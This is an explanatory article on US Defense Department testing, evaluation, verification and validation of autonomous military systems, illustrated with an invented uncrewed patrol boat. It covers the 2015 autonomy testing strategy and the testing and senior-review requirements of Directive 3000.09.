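# Testing autonomous military systems: the US Defense Department's approach and its relation to AI safety evaluation

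## What the Defense Department means by testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Test and evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV, is the US Department of Defense's name for the work of finding out whether a military system does what it should. Much of this work is older than computers. Engineers put a ship or a radio through trials, compare the results with what the buyer asked for, and report what they find. Autonomous systems, which choose some of their own actions, are harder to test because nobody can try them in every situation they may meet. A working group of military researchers addressed this problem in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018*, a research plan dated May 2015. Its appendix of definitions is a good place to start, though later policy documents fill gaps in it and sometimes change the meanings.

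An executive order of September 2025 permits the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a second name, but only Congress can change the legal name. The House of Representatives passed a defense bill on 22 July 2026 that would do so, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill* (2026). Congress had still not enacted the change by 26 October, when the Pentagon's spokesman was urging it to act, according to Defence24's *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump’s plans falling apart?* (2026).

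### The four words

The 2015 appendix has no entry for testing or evaluation, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines test and evaluation as the process of comparing a system or its components with requirements and specifications through testing, then judging what the results show about design, performance and ease of support. Testing produces data under stated conditions, and evaluation judges the data against a criterion. The distinction matters because the same data can support very different judgments. For example, forty successful runs in calm water are decent evidence of how a system performs in those conditions, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in a storm.

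The 2015 strategy defines verification as evidence that a system performs its intended functions and meets every performance requirement in its specification. The appendix summarizes this as the question "Did you build the system correctly?" Engineers can answer it by running trials. They can also write the requirements and the software in a formal mathematical language, then either prove that the program meets the requirements or have a computer search every possible execution for a violation.

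Validation is evidence that the system meets the needs of the people who asked for it, in the environment where they will use it. It answers the question "Is it the right solution to the problem?" A system that meets its specification can still fail validation, because the specification may misstate the need.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the navy orders an unarmed, uncrewed patrol boat that must watch a harbor mouth and keep clear of other vessels. Its specification requires it to stay at least 200 meters from every other vessel, day and night, in waves of up to two meters.

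Verification means checking whether the boat stays 200 meters away under those conditions. Testers can do this with trial runs, simulation and analysis of the steering software.

Validation tests whether a boat that obeys this rule lets the harbor's patrol crews do their job. In a channel 300 meters wide, a ferry in the middle leaves 150 meters on either side, so the boat has to wait until the ferry has gone. On a busy morning it may wait for hours, meeting its specification while leaving the harbor unwatched. Conversely, a boat that occasionally passes a ferry at 180 meters fails verification even if the crews are happy with it.

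Suppose all the evidence together suggests about one collision in 50,000 hours of patrol. Verification and validation can improve that estimate, but someone still has to decide whether the rate is low enough for a harbor full of ferries and accept the risk. Neither process determines who has the authority to do so.

### Certification, authority to operate and accreditation

TEVV results make up a body of evidence that goes to a certification board and ultimately to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next stage. Under the 2015 strategy, the results do not by themselves constitute acceptance of operational risk, imply certification or give authority to operate. The structured argument that uses this evidence to support the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe and secure is called an assurance case.

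Certification is an approval authority's formal acknowledgment that a system or program meets specific requirements. Many certifications stem from statutes or regulations, and a program without the right ones may be unable to test or field its system. The patrol boat might need a certification for its radio transmissions that would not cover its steering. The appendix does not define authority to operate, which in plain terms is an official's permission to use a system despite any remaining risk.

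Accreditation mostly concerns simulations. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general policy for operational and live fire testing, defines it as the official certification that the results of a model or simulation are acceptable for their intended use. The 2015 appendix adds a second sense, in which a neutral third party vouches for a certification program. The instruction's glossary defines verification and validation for simulations only. Verification means determining that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world from the perspective of its intended uses.

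When the harbor simulator passes verification, validation and accreditation, the result applies only to the simulator, though a hurried reader of the test report may take it as good news about the boat. Accreditation also holds for only one use, so a simulator that is good enough for encounters in open water may be useless for a crowded channel.

### The other meaning of "validation"

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, "validation" has a much more modest meaning. Developers set aside part of their data, called the validation data, try out several versions of a model on it, and keep the version that does best. The glossary of the 2025 guidebook covers both senses in consecutive entries. It defines "validation" as an assessment against the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable,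 and "validation data" as material for tuning a model during training.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, uses both senses too. It separates four sets of data:

- Training data, from which the model learns.
- Validation data, which come from the same population as the training data and serve to tune the model's settings.
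- Test data, which may also come from that population. Developers and testers share them, and use them to assess the model once its learning is complete.
- Independent test data, which have no item in common with the other sets and which testers do not share with the developers. They must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike those in training.

A high score on validation data is weak evidence of how a fielded system will perform, for two reasons. First, the validation data come from the same population as the training data. If the boat's vessel detector learned from summer photographs, its validation photographs are also from summer, and the score doesn't measure performance in fog. Second, when developers pick the version with the best validation score, chance tends to inflate that score. Suppose they compare twenty versions of the detector on 400 held-out photographs,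 and every version's true accuracy is 95 percent. The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. If the twenty scores varied independently, the best would on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy, near 97 percent. The real inflation would be smaller, because all twenty versions are tested on the same photographs and their scores tend to rise and fall together. The fresh, withheld data that the manual calls for remove this second problem, and reduce the first to the extent that testers represent real conditions.

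When a contractor reports that a model "has been validated", readers need to know which sense of the word the contractor means. Validating the boat requires testing it with its operators in conditions similar to those in the harbor.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

The 2015 strategy defines an automated system as one that works with little or no operator involvement but is limited to the specific actions its designers gave it, typically predetermined responses to well-defined tasks, whereas an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. The 2025 guidebook also distinguishes autonomy from AI, treating autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as a means of doing the task.

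An autopilot that holds a compass heading is automated, but it is not autonomous and does not use AI. It can only correct the rudder when the bow swings. A program that suggests ship types for the photographs on an analyst's screen uses AI but is not autonomous, since the analyst makes every decision and the program moves nothing in the physical world. The guidebook does not cover such decision aids.

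Autonomy without AI is harder to find, and whether it exists depends on how AI is defined. Suppose a patrol boat plans its route using only hand-written rules and a search procedure, and finds its own way around a drifting barge that no one had planned for. The boat is autonomous and contains no machine learning. But the guidebook also counts complex rule-based programming as AI, under names such as expert or symbolic AI, so the boat is an example of autonomy without AI only if AI means machine learning. Many people use the term that way, so it is worth checking which meaning is intended.

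Most real systems combine AI and autonomy. The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle. One component uses machine learning to interpret camera video, another plans the route (possibly by rules alone), and a third combines their outputs to control braking, steering and signaling. Testers can examine each component separately, but they also have to test the whole vehicle, because some interactions between components appear only when they run together. Testers evaluate the AI component mainly with measures of performance, such as the share of pedestrians it detects, and the autonomous system with measures of effectiveness, such as whether the cargo arrives. The degree of autonomy can also change during a trip. The vehicle might drive itself on clear roads, then pull over at a construction site and wait for a remote operator, and testers have to cover that handover too.

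The department's definitions have also changed. The 2024 manual calls a system autonomous if it has the authority to make decisions independently, without human intervention, and drops the condition about unforeseen situations. An unsupervised boat following a long but complete script could count as autonomous under the manual, but would be automated under the 2015 wording. The older definition is more useful for thinking about tests because it includes the situations that make verification difficult. Verification compares behavior with a specification, but an autonomous system is meant to handle situations its specification does not list. A general rule such as the 200-meter distance still applies in those situations, but testers cannot list them all and test each one.

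### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

Developmental testing takes place during a system's development to find faults, measure technical progress and check the design against the specification. Under the department's general test policy, as summarized in the 2025 guidebook, this work starts while officials are still writing the requirements, so that testers can object to any that no one could measure or meet. In practice, according to the guidebook, testers have often had minimal involvement at this early stage.

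Operational testing assesses whether the system is fit for military use. Instruction 5000.98 requires the test to use a system representative of what the forces will receive, realistic combat conditions and typical military users. For the patrol boat, this means testing a production-standard boat supervised by sailors with ordinary training, rather than a hand-built prototype supervised by the engineers who designed it.

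Live fire testing exposes a system, configured for combat, to the threats it is likely to meet or to accredited stand-ins for them. It also includes firing offensive weapons at realistic targets. Despite the name, the instruction also counts cyberattacks, radio-frequency and laser weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards as threats. For AI-enabled systems, the 2024 manual adds attacks on the AI itself, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train or test a model, and evasion, in which someone feeds the system deceptive input. For example, an approaching vessel could have a hull pattern that makes the boat's detector miss it.

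These kinds of testing overlap. The instruction encourages operational testers to use data from developmental trials that were realistic enough, but it still requires dedicated operational and live fire events.

Operational and live fire tests feed four judgments, each with a definition in the instruction:

- Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. The subject is the unit. A boat with excellent sensors is ineffective if its operators cannot make use of what it reports.
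- Operational suitability is the degree to which the forces can place the system in field use and keep it there. It takes in reliability, maintenance, training, logistics, the human interface and safety. A boat that patrols well and breaks down every second day is effective, when it runs, and unsuitable.
- Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can survive an attack and resume the mission. It depends on how easily an enemy can find and hit the system, how much damage a hit does, and how fast the crew can recover.
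- Lethality is the degree to which an offensive capability can destroy, disrupt or degrade a target's critical functions. The evaluation includes damage beyond the intended target. It does not apply to the boat unless someone arms it.

The instruction calls for these judgments to hold in environments that are contested (an enemy is interfering), congested (other military and civilian systems crowd the space) and constrained (regulations limit where forces may operate). All three conditions could apply at once, for example in a wartime harbor.

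### Who does what

The descriptions of roles below are based on the policy texts of December 2024, supplemented by the 2015 strategy and the 2025 guidebook. The department has since cut the staff of the operational test office.

| Office or official | Role |
|---|---|
| Program manager | Runs the development, production and upkeep of a system, and answers to the milestone decision authority for its cost, schedule and performance. |
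| Developmental test office (Director, Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments) | Issues guidance on developmental testing from within the organization of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who approves the developmental test strategies of certain major programs and advises on others under oversight. |
| Service test agencies | Plan and conduct operational tests for the military departments and report what they find. |
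| Operational test office (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) | Selects systems for oversight, reviews their operational and live fire testing, and reports on it independently. |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Issues guidance and methods for testing AI, and works with the research and engineering under secretary and the operational test office on common tools. |
| Milestone decision authority | Decides whether a program may proceed, in light of the evidence and the remaining risk. |

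A program manager is accountable for cost and schedule, and a bad result late in testing hurts both. The service test agencies therefore report to the chief of their service rather than to the program manager, and the operational test office is outside the services, serving as the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on operational and live fire testing.

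## The 2015–2018 strategy for testing autonomy

All of these offices rely on testers having methods that work, and by 2010 some military researchers doubted that such methods existed for autonomous systems. The 2015 strategy was meant to organize research on better methods. It described four challenges, six gaps in existing practice and five research goals, and proposed gathering most of the evidence much earlier in a system's development.

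### Why the department wanted a strategy

In the summary of *Technology Horizons* (2010), its plan for research over the next two decades, the U.S. Air Force expected enormous gains from autonomous systems. Engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but officials could certify only relatively low levels of autonomy because they lacked suitable methods of verification and validation. An adaptive system can receive so many different inputs that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of them. The Air Force concluded that existing methods could not verify such systems, so nobody could certify them for anything beyond comparatively trivial uses. It also worried that an adversary willing to skip certification could field systems with far more autonomy and gain an advantage.

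On 19 April 2011 the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priority areas for research investment in fiscal years 2013 to 2017, according to the Department of Defense strategy. The department's research office set up a council for each area. The autonomy council, later renamed the Autonomy Community of Interest, created working groups on human-machine interaction, teams of autonomous systems, machine perception and reasoning, and testing. The testing group wrote the strategy. Most of its members came from military laboratories, test centers and intelligence offices, and the group drew the strategy's list of challenges from workshops held in fiscal year 2013.

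The working group also cited *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense. The Board found that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the forces. The services had sent prototypes to meet urgent needs in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the working group's summary, fielded autonomous systems had bypassed the formal test process.

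The Air Force said a lack of test methods kept autonomous systems out of use, while the Board described systems that were already in use although nobody had finished testing them. Urgency explains the Board's finding better than missing methods do, since designers had built these early systems mainly for remote operation, with little attention to autonomy. Better test methods would not have stopped commanders from asking for prototypes in wartime.

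The Board also found problems with methods, most concretely at test ranges. Safety staff typically confined an unmanned system to an area based on a scripted path. If the system left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the safety mechanism damaged or destroyed the system. This practice makes it hard to test a system meant to choose its own route.

### What kind of document it was

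The working group intended the Department of Defense document as groundwork for a technology roadmap, with a framework to help the department align its research projects. The document has "investment strategy" in its title but contains no spending figures. It sets no dates for reaching its goals, and weapons programs are not required to follow it. An earlier roadmap, drafted unofficially by the test analyst Tenorio in 2010, scheduled the testing of single systems for 2010–2014, of teams for 2015–2019 and of collaborating autonomous systems for 2020–2025.

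*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a March 2015 briefing that predates the strategy by two months, supplies some of the missing details. Bornstein put the department's spending on all autonomy research at $149 million for that fiscal year and sorted the testing work into near-, mid- and far-term stages. In the mid term, researchers would adapt formal methods, develop standard metrics and make simulation and test results easier to reuse. In the far term, they would demonstrate combined evidence from design, integration and testing for one fully autonomous system.

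The working group did not specifically include systems for cyberspace operations, though it thought some of its techniques could apply to them. The strategy may not fully apply to software that acts only inside computer networks, because several of its ideas depend on a safe fallback. A safe fallback is easier to define for a boat, which can usually stop its engine, than for a program that has already changed files on someone else's machine.

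### The four challenges

The working group named each challenge in general terms. The examples below use the invented patrol boat, and their numbers are illustrative.

State-space explosion is the rapid growth in the number of situations testers would have to cover. Suppose 20 factors describe an encounter between the boat and another vessel, such as visibility, wave height and the other vessel's speed, and each factor has five possible values. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator running a thousand per second would need about 3,000 years to cover them, and one more factor would raise that to 15,000 years. Some autonomous systems are also nondeterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, so running each combination once would not be enough.

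Unpredictable environments make this worse, partly because people react to what the system does. A ferry captain might see the patrol boat slow down and decide to pass ahead of it. When the boat turns to make room, the captain misreads the turn and changes course again. Testers therefore have to consider sequences of moves as well as single situations. The system's past can also matter, since two boats with the same software and in the same position may act differently if one has adapted its behavior after a near miss.

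Emergent behavior comes from interactions, either between systems or between factors that look unimportant on their own. For example, two patrol boats that both give way to any nearby vessel might meet at the harbor mouth and wait for each other indefinitely, even though each would pass a test on its own. Testers normally use a method called design of experiments, which varies several factors in a planned pattern so that analysts can separate their effects. The working group questioned how well this method works when the system under test adapts its decisions.

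Human-machine communication covers the handover of control and, more broadly, whether operators understand what the machine is doing. Suppose the boat stops in fog and the operator's screen shows only the word "holding". The boat may be waiting for a ferry to pass, or its radar may have failed. An operator who trusts the boat too much could leave it drifting in the channel without working radar, while one who trusts it too little could take over and steer toward a ferry that the boat had already detected. The Department of Defense strategy treats trust as a state of mind in the user rather than a property of the system, so testing only the boat cannot show whether its operators trust it to the right degree.

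### Six gaps and five goals

The challenges come from the nature of autonomy. The gaps are shortcomings in how the department was designing and testing systems in 2015:

- Requirements. Officials did not write or analyze requirements for autonomous systems to make sure that testers could verify them. An instruction to "behave sensibly near other vessels" gives testers nothing to measure. The department also lacked metrics for comparing a system with a human operator.
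- Models and standards. Engineers had no standard way of modeling an autonomous system from early research through testing, which made it hard to trace a feature back to the requirement behind it.
- Test capabilities. Ranges, test beds and staff skills did not suit systems that learn, and late discovery of errors was making redesign increasingly expensive.
- Reliance on operators. Certification often assumed that a person would step in when the software met a situation it could not handle. That assumption weakens when the operator has only intermittent contact with the system.
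- Checks during operation. The operator also served as monitor, kill switch and means of recovery. The working group wanted ways to confine a learning system's behavior so that these jobs would not depend on a person alone.
- Reuse of evidence. Engineers mostly wrote safety arguments by hand, using subjective judgment, and often could not reuse them. Regulations also drew on the failures of similar older systems, and a new kind of system may have no such history.

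The working group did not pair its goals with these gaps, but their contents suggest the following matches.

| Goal | What researchers should develop | Gaps it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements development and analysis | Tools that turn restricted English into mathematical statements, so that engineers can check requirements for conflicts and testability | Requirements |
| 2. Evidence-based design and implementation | Design methods that provide evidence of correct behavior at every level, including proofs where possible | Models and standards |
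| 3. Cumulative evidence | Common data formats and measures, so that early research results can reduce the number of conditions left for final tests | Test capabilities (in part), reuse of evidence |
| 4. Run-time prediction and recovery | A simple mechanism that provably keeps a complex system within allowed behavior | Checks during operation, reliance on operators (in part) |
| 5. Assurance arguments | Reusable templates for assurance cases, and ways to check that the argument itself is valid | Reuse of evidence |

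The five goals cover the human operator least well. Run-time assurance would relieve operators of some monitoring, but none of them deals with operator training, displays, or measuring whether a handover works. The separate working group on human-machine interaction did take up trust and handover, as Bornstein described, but its stated goals were about making collaboration work rather than testing whether it does.

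Goal 3 also covers test capabilities only in part. It includes data and test design but not the physical ranges, which needed work too. The Defense Science Board had said in 2012 that the department would probably have to improve them.

### Changing the "V" model

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. They work down the left arm from requirements through design to individual components, then up the right arm, testing the components, the assembled subsystems and finally the whole system. Each level of testing checks the work at the same height on the opposite arm. Engineers therefore don't fully test the requirements until the end, when mistakes in them cost the most to fix.

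Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a modified V, which the working group adopted. Engineers would carry out verification and validation during and between all the major steps, checking the requirements before designing anything and the models before building from them. Most of the testing and evaluation would take place before the complete system reached a test range. The final developmental and operational tests would then confirm the evidence already gathered.

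The patrol boat, for example, cannot keep its 200-meter rule while passing a ferry in a narrow channel. Under the modified model, an engineer would find this conflict by comparing the rule with a chart of the channel before anyone wrote the steering software. With the classic model, the navy might discover it when sailors tried the finished boat in a harbor.

Other faults are harder to catch early. To combine evidence about separate components, engineers state what each one guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The steering software might guarantee the 200-meter distance on the assumption that the detector reports every vessel within a kilometer. If the detector misses a kayak, the guarantee no longer applies, even if its proof has no errors. Early evidence is reliable only if such assumptions hold, and checking them can require testing the assembled boat in a real harbor.

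The working group claimed, without giving data, that the difficulty of testing is inversely proportional to the amount of verification and validation done during early design. Early work plausibly makes later testing easier, but the strategy provides no basis for estimating how much effort a program would save.

### Is exhaustive testing possible?

The case for the strategy depends heavily on the claim that nobody can test an autonomous system exhaustively. The claim is correct if exhaustive testing means trying every situation, as the patrol boat's 95 trillion combinations suggest. The true number is much larger, because real encounters involve continuous quantities such as speed and bearing.

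However, testing can still be informative about such a system. The Air Force argued in 2010 that testers could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. This is why a pollster can estimate the views of a large country from about a thousand people. Similarly, a thousand randomly chosen encounters give about as much information on the boat's average failure rate whether there are a billion possible encounters or a trillion.

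The main difficulty is choosing the sample. Testers need encounters that resemble those the boat will meet, and they may not know what those are. An enemy, unlike ordinary traffic, would look for the cases the boat handles worst. Detecting very rare failures requires very large samples, and a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one they tested. These are stronger objections than the size of the state space alone, and the working group's points about unpredictable environments and adaptation cover several of them.

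Some parts of a system can also be analyzed exhaustively. The Department of Defense strategy includes model checking, in which a computer searches every possible execution of a program. Engineers could do this for a small program that decides when the boat must stop, but not for the harbor. If they simplified the program first, the result would apply only to the simplified version.

The working group also claimed that ordinary software never had exhaustive testing either, but the strategy is inconsistent on this point. In the passage on human-machine communication, the working group wrote that current certification removes the need for trust by exercising all possible operational situations. Under the run-time goal, it called the belief in exhaustive testing a "misguided assumption" and argued that confidence in safety-critical software comes from quality steps, checklists and verification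 practices, citing C. Michael Holloway's work on a civil aviation software standard.

Simple arithmetic supports the later passage. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. Some very small functions can be tested exhaustively. One with a single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer running a million tests per second can finish in 72 minutes. Whole programs usually have far too many possible inputs to test this way.

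The contradiction may come partly from two meanings of "exhaustive". In 2012 the Defense Science Board described agencies as used to validating every individual requirement through regression testing, in which testers rerun their tests after a change. A program can have a few thousand requirements, and testers can check each one at least once, but checking each one under all possible conditions would take far more tests.

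The comparison with ordinary software shows that a lack of exhaustive testing is not by itself a reason to reject an autonomous system, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. People trusted older software partly because they had experience with similar systems and a human operator could step in. The gaps the working group listed are reasons an autonomous system may have neither safeguard. Trust in such a system then has to come from something else, and in 2015 the proposed replacements were still research goals.

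### What followed

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) also judged the department's test methods inadequate for software that learns, because its behavior changes with experience and there may be no single correct answer to compare with the output. The study recommended running thousands of simulated cases, measuring performance statistically, and then using real-world trials to check that the simulation matched reality, including in extreme cases. It suggested logistics planning as a good first trial of new test methods, since experts can easily judge whether a supply plan is good.

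The Board emphasized testing after a system enters service more than the working group did. The 2015 strategy mainly gathers evidence earlier and relies on monitoring once the system is in use. The Board wanted repeated evaluation throughout the system's life, with new software released in small steps. It also argued that the department's strong separation between developmental and operational testing conflicts with the best known ways of managing learning software. Merging the two kinds of testing could involve users earlier, but would risk some of the operational testers' independence from program managers.

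Both groups also liked the idea of treating a machine somewhat like a trainee. The working group hoped that systems could build up precedent through past performance, as in case law, and that training could become a method of certification. Bornstein described a department study that would compare the "pedigree" of a learning algorithm with the competence of a human operator. In 2016 the Defense Science Board suggested that the way people qualify could be a starting point for research on qualifying learning systems. The analogy has limits. An examiner can infer a lot from a short driving test because human drivers share eyesight, common sense and a fear of crashing. A program that passes the same test may lack abilities that the examiner never thought to check, and a software update can suddenly change its behavior.

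The research community kept the five goals for at least three years. Schuette's 2017 briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, listed them almost unchanged. It also included ways to assess systems that learn and change their behavior among the "enduring gaps" in autonomy research.

A year later, Kearns's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2018) listed the same goals and reported about $520 million for autonomy research in fiscal year 2018. That total includes ancillary work, which the $149 million in the 2015 briefing may not, so the two figures may not be comparable. Kearns described dedicated research on testing as a continuing area of low investment, but noted that some testing research was in programs counted under other headings. This is the clearest evidence of how the strategy worked as an investment plan, and it suggests that testing remained a low funding priority in the strategy's final year.

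The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced a related program called Assured Autonomy in 2017. Its goal was to find ways to give continuing assurance for systems that learn, by combining methods used during design with monitoring during operation. This is close to the strategy's second, fourth and fifth goals, but the similarity does not show that the strategy led to the program.

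The evidence of continuity is firmer in the department's later guidance. The developmental test office, DTE&A, held workshops on testing autonomy in 2019 and 2022. It also sponsors an effort, led by the department's center for statistical test methods, to collect good practice from government, industry and universities. Darryl Ahner of that center contributed to the 2015 strategy. DTE&A then prepared the developmental testing guidebook published in September 2025.

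The Department of Defense guidebook recommends practices to testers, whereas the strategy set goals for researchers. Both recommend involving testers while officials are still writing requirements, but in practice this has often not happened, so the problem remained a decade later. The guidebook's separate tests of components fit the strategy's aim of building up evidence from the parts, but testers must also test the whole system, which limits how much of the evidence they can gather earlier, on the left side of the V.

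Neither of the later briefings measures progress toward the five goals. Under new capabilities for testing, Kearns listed two activities, a workshop and a university research program, but no results. Elsewhere on the same slide, she cited a cargo helicopter that had flown without a pilot in exercises with Marines. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Autonomy Communities of Interest* page lists the strategy and a technical assessment of autonomy, but no document labeled as a review of the strategy. Ten years after the strategy, *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, called it "more critical than ever" to establish rigorous methods of assurance for military AI and autonomy.

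The working group did not record how long testing took or what it cost in 2015, and it set no numerical target for improving either. A review of the strategy's results may exist, but it would have had little to compare them with.

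## Finding out which rules apply and who must approve

Weapons programs' duties come from the department's directives, instructions and manuals, not from the 2015 strategy. To know which of these documents apply, a program office has to determine whether the system is a weapon, whether it can select and engage targets without further human action, which acquisition pathway the program follows, and whether the operational test office has put the system on its oversight list.

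The patrol boat is unarmed, so the department's best-known rule on autonomy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover it. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and cyberspace capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update to reporters, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The navy would still have to test the boat under the general test instructions and the 2024 manual.

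Since 2020, the department has had six acquisition pathways, or sets of procedures for buying something, including separate ones for major weapons, urgent needs and software (Lugo and Davis, 2026, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*). The pathway determines which documents a program writes and when officials review them. The oversight list determines who approves the test plans. The operational test office must approve the operational and live fire plans for major programs and others on the list. The directive's testing requirements apply to a weapon on any pathway, whether or not it is on the list.

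### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive treats a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system that meets this test counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets for the operator, and control when to fire at the selected ones.

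A specific group means something like one particular flotilla, not a type of vessel. If the navy arms the patrol boat and an operator tells it to fire at any speedboat of a certain model, the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense. The boat is therefore acting as an autonomous weapon.

This definition of autonomy differs from the one in the 2015 strategy, which depended on whether a system could respond to situations nobody had programmed it for. A gun turret that fires at anything approaching above a fixed speed is automated under the 2015 definition but an autonomous weapon under the directive. A missile that finds its own way around unexpected obstacles to a target chosen by a pilot is autonomous under the 2015 definition but not an autonomous weapon under the directive. The directive's definition determines who must approve a weapon, but the 2015 definition is a better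 guide to how hard the weapon will be to test.

The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2026 a defense official said that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the official meant that a human must approve every engagement, the directive's text does not support the claim, because it sets out an approval process for weapons that need no further action from an operator once activated.

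The Arms Control Association noted that the human-judgment requirement dates from the first version of the directive, issued in November 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, described the January 2023 version as its first major update. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flow chart and a working group to advise programs, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and for that reason called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

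### Testing and retesting under the directive

Every weapon that the directive covers must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of its hardware and software, and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. The tests must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior, one of the four challenges in the 2015 strategy. Together with training and doctrine, they should provide sufficient confidence on three points:

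- The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- It completes engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it breaks off or asks an operator before continuing.
- It is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive gives no number for any of these. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. An armed boat that never fired would never hit the wrong vessel, but it would not meet this definition if its mission required firing. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not set those thresholds. A program office therefore cannot calculate from the directive how many trials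 it needs.

After the initial operational test, any further change to the system requires appropriate checks that critical safety features still work. Testers also look for new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe what the system is doing. Each new or revised state needs its own testing, and a change in how the system can move between states may require another operational test of the whole system. The operational test office decides how much of this work is necessary.

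Suppose the armed boat has six operating states, such as patrolling, tracking and firing. A table pairing each state with every state, including itself, has 36 entries. Adding a seventh state raises the total to 49, which makes 13 more transitions to consider. Some transitions, such as going straight from maintenance to firing, should be impossible, and testers would want evidence that they are.

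Machine learning complicates this method. Retraining a vessel detector can change which boats the system recognizes without adding a state or a transition. The general duty to check every change still applies, but the directive's most specific triggers for more testing might not.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software on new data to correct unintended behavior in service. Each correction also needs testing. If engineers fix a fault in the boat in two days but the retest takes three months, the fix takes more than three months to reach the harbor.

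### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

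At the earlier review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that test plans are adequate for the harm a mistake could cause and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the review before fielding, they check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. A system for monitoring changes in the weapon's use and surroundings must also be in place, and the legal review must be complete.

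The 2023 version of the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use under any acquisition approach, including prototyping, so calling an autonomous weapon a prototype does not avoid the review. This matters because the Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the services had sent prototypes to war without completing operational testing.

Several exemptions do. The variants of the patrol boat below, all invented, show where the lines fall.

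| Variant of the boat | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, watches the harbor and avoids other vessels | No | No |
| Armed, but fires only at vessels that an operator has selected | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Armed, shoots down drones attacking it while an operator supervises | Yes | No, because it defends an uncrewed vessel against materiel targets |
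| Jams the electronics of approaching drones on its own | Yes | No, because the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic and the targets are materiel |
| Armed, seeks out and fires at hostile vessels across its patrol area | Yes | Yes |

Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the targets are materiel. These exemptions remove only the senior review, so the testing requirements still apply. The department's acquisition rules are supposed to make programs document why they qualify for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding.

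An approved weapon must go through both stages of review again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the section on testing, so it appears that a weapon exempted from the review must still be tested. But no senior official would have to check that the testing was adequate before the weapon reached the forces.

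Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the senior review is in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. Human Rights Watch reported that in January 2023 an official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had. Programs may have stayed within the exemptions, or reviews may have taken place in secret.

### Binding rules and guidance

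Programs have to follow the department's directives, instructions and manuals. Guidebooks and frameworks recommend ways to meet their requirements, but a program can usually choose another way.

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Instruction 5000.89 (2020) | Binding | Test and evaluation in general |
| Instruction 5000.98 (2024) | Binding | Operational and live fire testing |
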